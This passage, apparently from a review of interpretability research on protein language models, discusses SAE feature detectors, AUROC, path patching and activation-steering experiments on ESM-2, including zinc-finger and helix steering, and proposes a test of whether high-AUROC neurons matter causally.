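In MetXA, a detector for another domain mattered about as much as a detector for the protein's own domain. One of the detectors for other domains has an AUROC of 0.983 for a domain that binds the coenzymes FAD and NAD. An AUROC calculation would count its activity in MetXA as a false positive, yet contact prediction depends on it. Nainani and colleagues suggest that the model cross-checks related folds. The domain names may also describe only part of what these features respond to, in which case the second claim holds for them but the third does not.

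Path patching tests whether one feature acts through another. The researchers gave an early motif feature its value from the failed run and recorded the resulting value of a later domain feature. In a fresh successful run, they set only the domain feature to that value and measured how much contact recovery fell. Several motif features affected the prediction through the detector of MetXA's own domain, and nearly all the late domain detectors received input from at least one motif feature.

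This is better evidence of a mechanism than any AUROC, because it traces an effect from one labelled feature through another to the output. A comparison with unlabelled features would make it stronger. In MetXA, the links counted as important are the top 316 of the 1,580 tested, and only 28 of those 316 join two labelled features. The features also leave out part of what the model uses. In layer 8 of MetXA, the part of the activations that the SAE failed to reconstruct gave a recovery of 0.255 on its own, against a target of 0.40. Nainani and colleagues limit their conclusions to these two proteins and to causes inside the model.

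### Steering with the best detector

If a feature both detects a concept and controls it, forcing the feature on should make the model produce the concept. In steering tests, the best zinc-finger detector in the smallest ESM-2, an SAE feature with an F1 of 0.907, never produced a complete zinc finger. Hinjos and Urcelay started from random sequences of 25 to 40 residues, hid every residue, set the feature to a fixed value at every position and sampled new amino acids. They did this 100 times per sequence and kept the version with the highest activation. The fixed values ranged from the highest level in real proteins to eight times that level. This gave 1,600 steered sequences, half of them made with a correction that pulls edited activations back towards realistic ones.

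The feature still had an effect. With the correction, the share of sequences with at least a partial match to the zinc-finger family rose from 67% without steering to as much as 99%, mainly because the sequences contained more histidine. Hinjos and Urcelay attribute the lack of complete motifs to spacing, which uniform steering cannot control.

A rough calculation supports them. If residues are chosen independently, with cysteine and histidine at their usual frequencies (1.4% and 2.3%), about one 30-residue sequence in 130,000 has the two cysteines and two histidines of a zinc finger in a suitable arrangement. Raising histidine to 10% increases this to about one in 7,000, which is still too rare to expect in 1,600 attempts.

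Helices need no such spacing, and the clamp worked for them. Without the correction, clamping at the lowest setting raised the share of residues in helices from 0.54 to 0.73. But the correction alone raised it to 0.77, and adding the clamp brought it only to 0.78. The run at zero strength is an essential control because, without it, anyone comparing the corrected, steered sequences with untreated ones would have attributed to the feature an effect that came almost entirely from the correction.

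Hinjos and Urcelay also question their choice of feature, since they had assumed that the feature that best identifies a concept would also best control it. Testing whether the model uses the feature in real proteins would require removing the feature while the model processes proteins that contain zinc fingers, then measuring the model's predictions at the binding residues.

The earlier study *Automated Neuron Labelling Enables Generative Steering and Interpretability in Protein Language Models*, by Banerjee and three colleagues, steered single units without an SAE. A language model described each unit based on the proteins that activated it most, and a language model then picked the units whose descriptions fitted a target property. The researchers repeatedly masked and resampled parts of a sequence while changing the chosen units' activations. They multiplied the activations by 10 and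 added 3 in one ESM-2 model, and multiplied by 200 and added 10 in a smaller one.

They measured molecular weight, average hydrophobicity and an instability index, all computed from the sequence. Steering towards "high" and "low" versions of each property moved the sequences apart, while randomly chosen units without a biological label had no consistent effect. That supports the second claim and, to some extent, the third. But the control may not be matched for the size of the change, because multiplying by 200 changes a strongly active unit much more than a weakly active one, and units without a clear label may be less active.

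Pushing the units in the opposite direction reversed the effect on hydrophobicity, had no clear effect on instability, and raised molecular weight whether the units were labelled "high" or "low". If large pushes of any kind tend to raise molecular weight, part of the original effect on molecular weight may not be specific to those units.

Of 100 sequences steered towards zinc fingers, one had the complete pattern. This is compatible with a true rate from 0.03% to 5%, and without a count from unsteered sequences it is hard to tell whether steering the chosen units produced the pattern. The method keeps most residues in place at each step, so later choices can fit earlier ones, which makes correct spacing easier to reach than in the clamping experiment. The proteins would probably not fold, since their estimated folding energies were between about 100 and 172 kcal/mol, far outside the 5 to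 15 that the researchers give as typical.

The study provides little evidence about AUROC because its labels come from written descriptions of whole proteins. It may not concern feed-forward neurons either. The six example units from the 12-layer model are all numbered below 480, the width of the residual stream, whereas each feed-forward layer has 1,920 neurons. The steering tests also did not measure how removing the units affects ordinary predictions.

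### Comparing AUROC with importance directly

The protein studies use better methods than the image studies. Replacing activations with values from a similar protein avoids much of the damage that setting them to zero causes, attribution makes it practical to screen every neuron, and path patching can follow an effect between layers. But the two studies that combined AUROC with causal tests both started from important units, so neither shows whether selective units matter more than others, which is the question Morcos and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues disagreed on.

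To test whether a protein model uses its high-scoring neurons, a researcher would score every neuron in a layer, not only the important ones. They would then use attribution to estimate each neuron's effect on predictions that depend on its best-matching concept and on predictions that do not, and compare high-AUROC and low-AUROC neurons whose activations and output vectors are of similar size. They would check the attribution estimates by actually replacing the activations of a sample of neurons from both groups. Using different proteins for the AUROC and the causal test would keep chance patterns in one set of sequences from raising both the AUROC and the measured effect.
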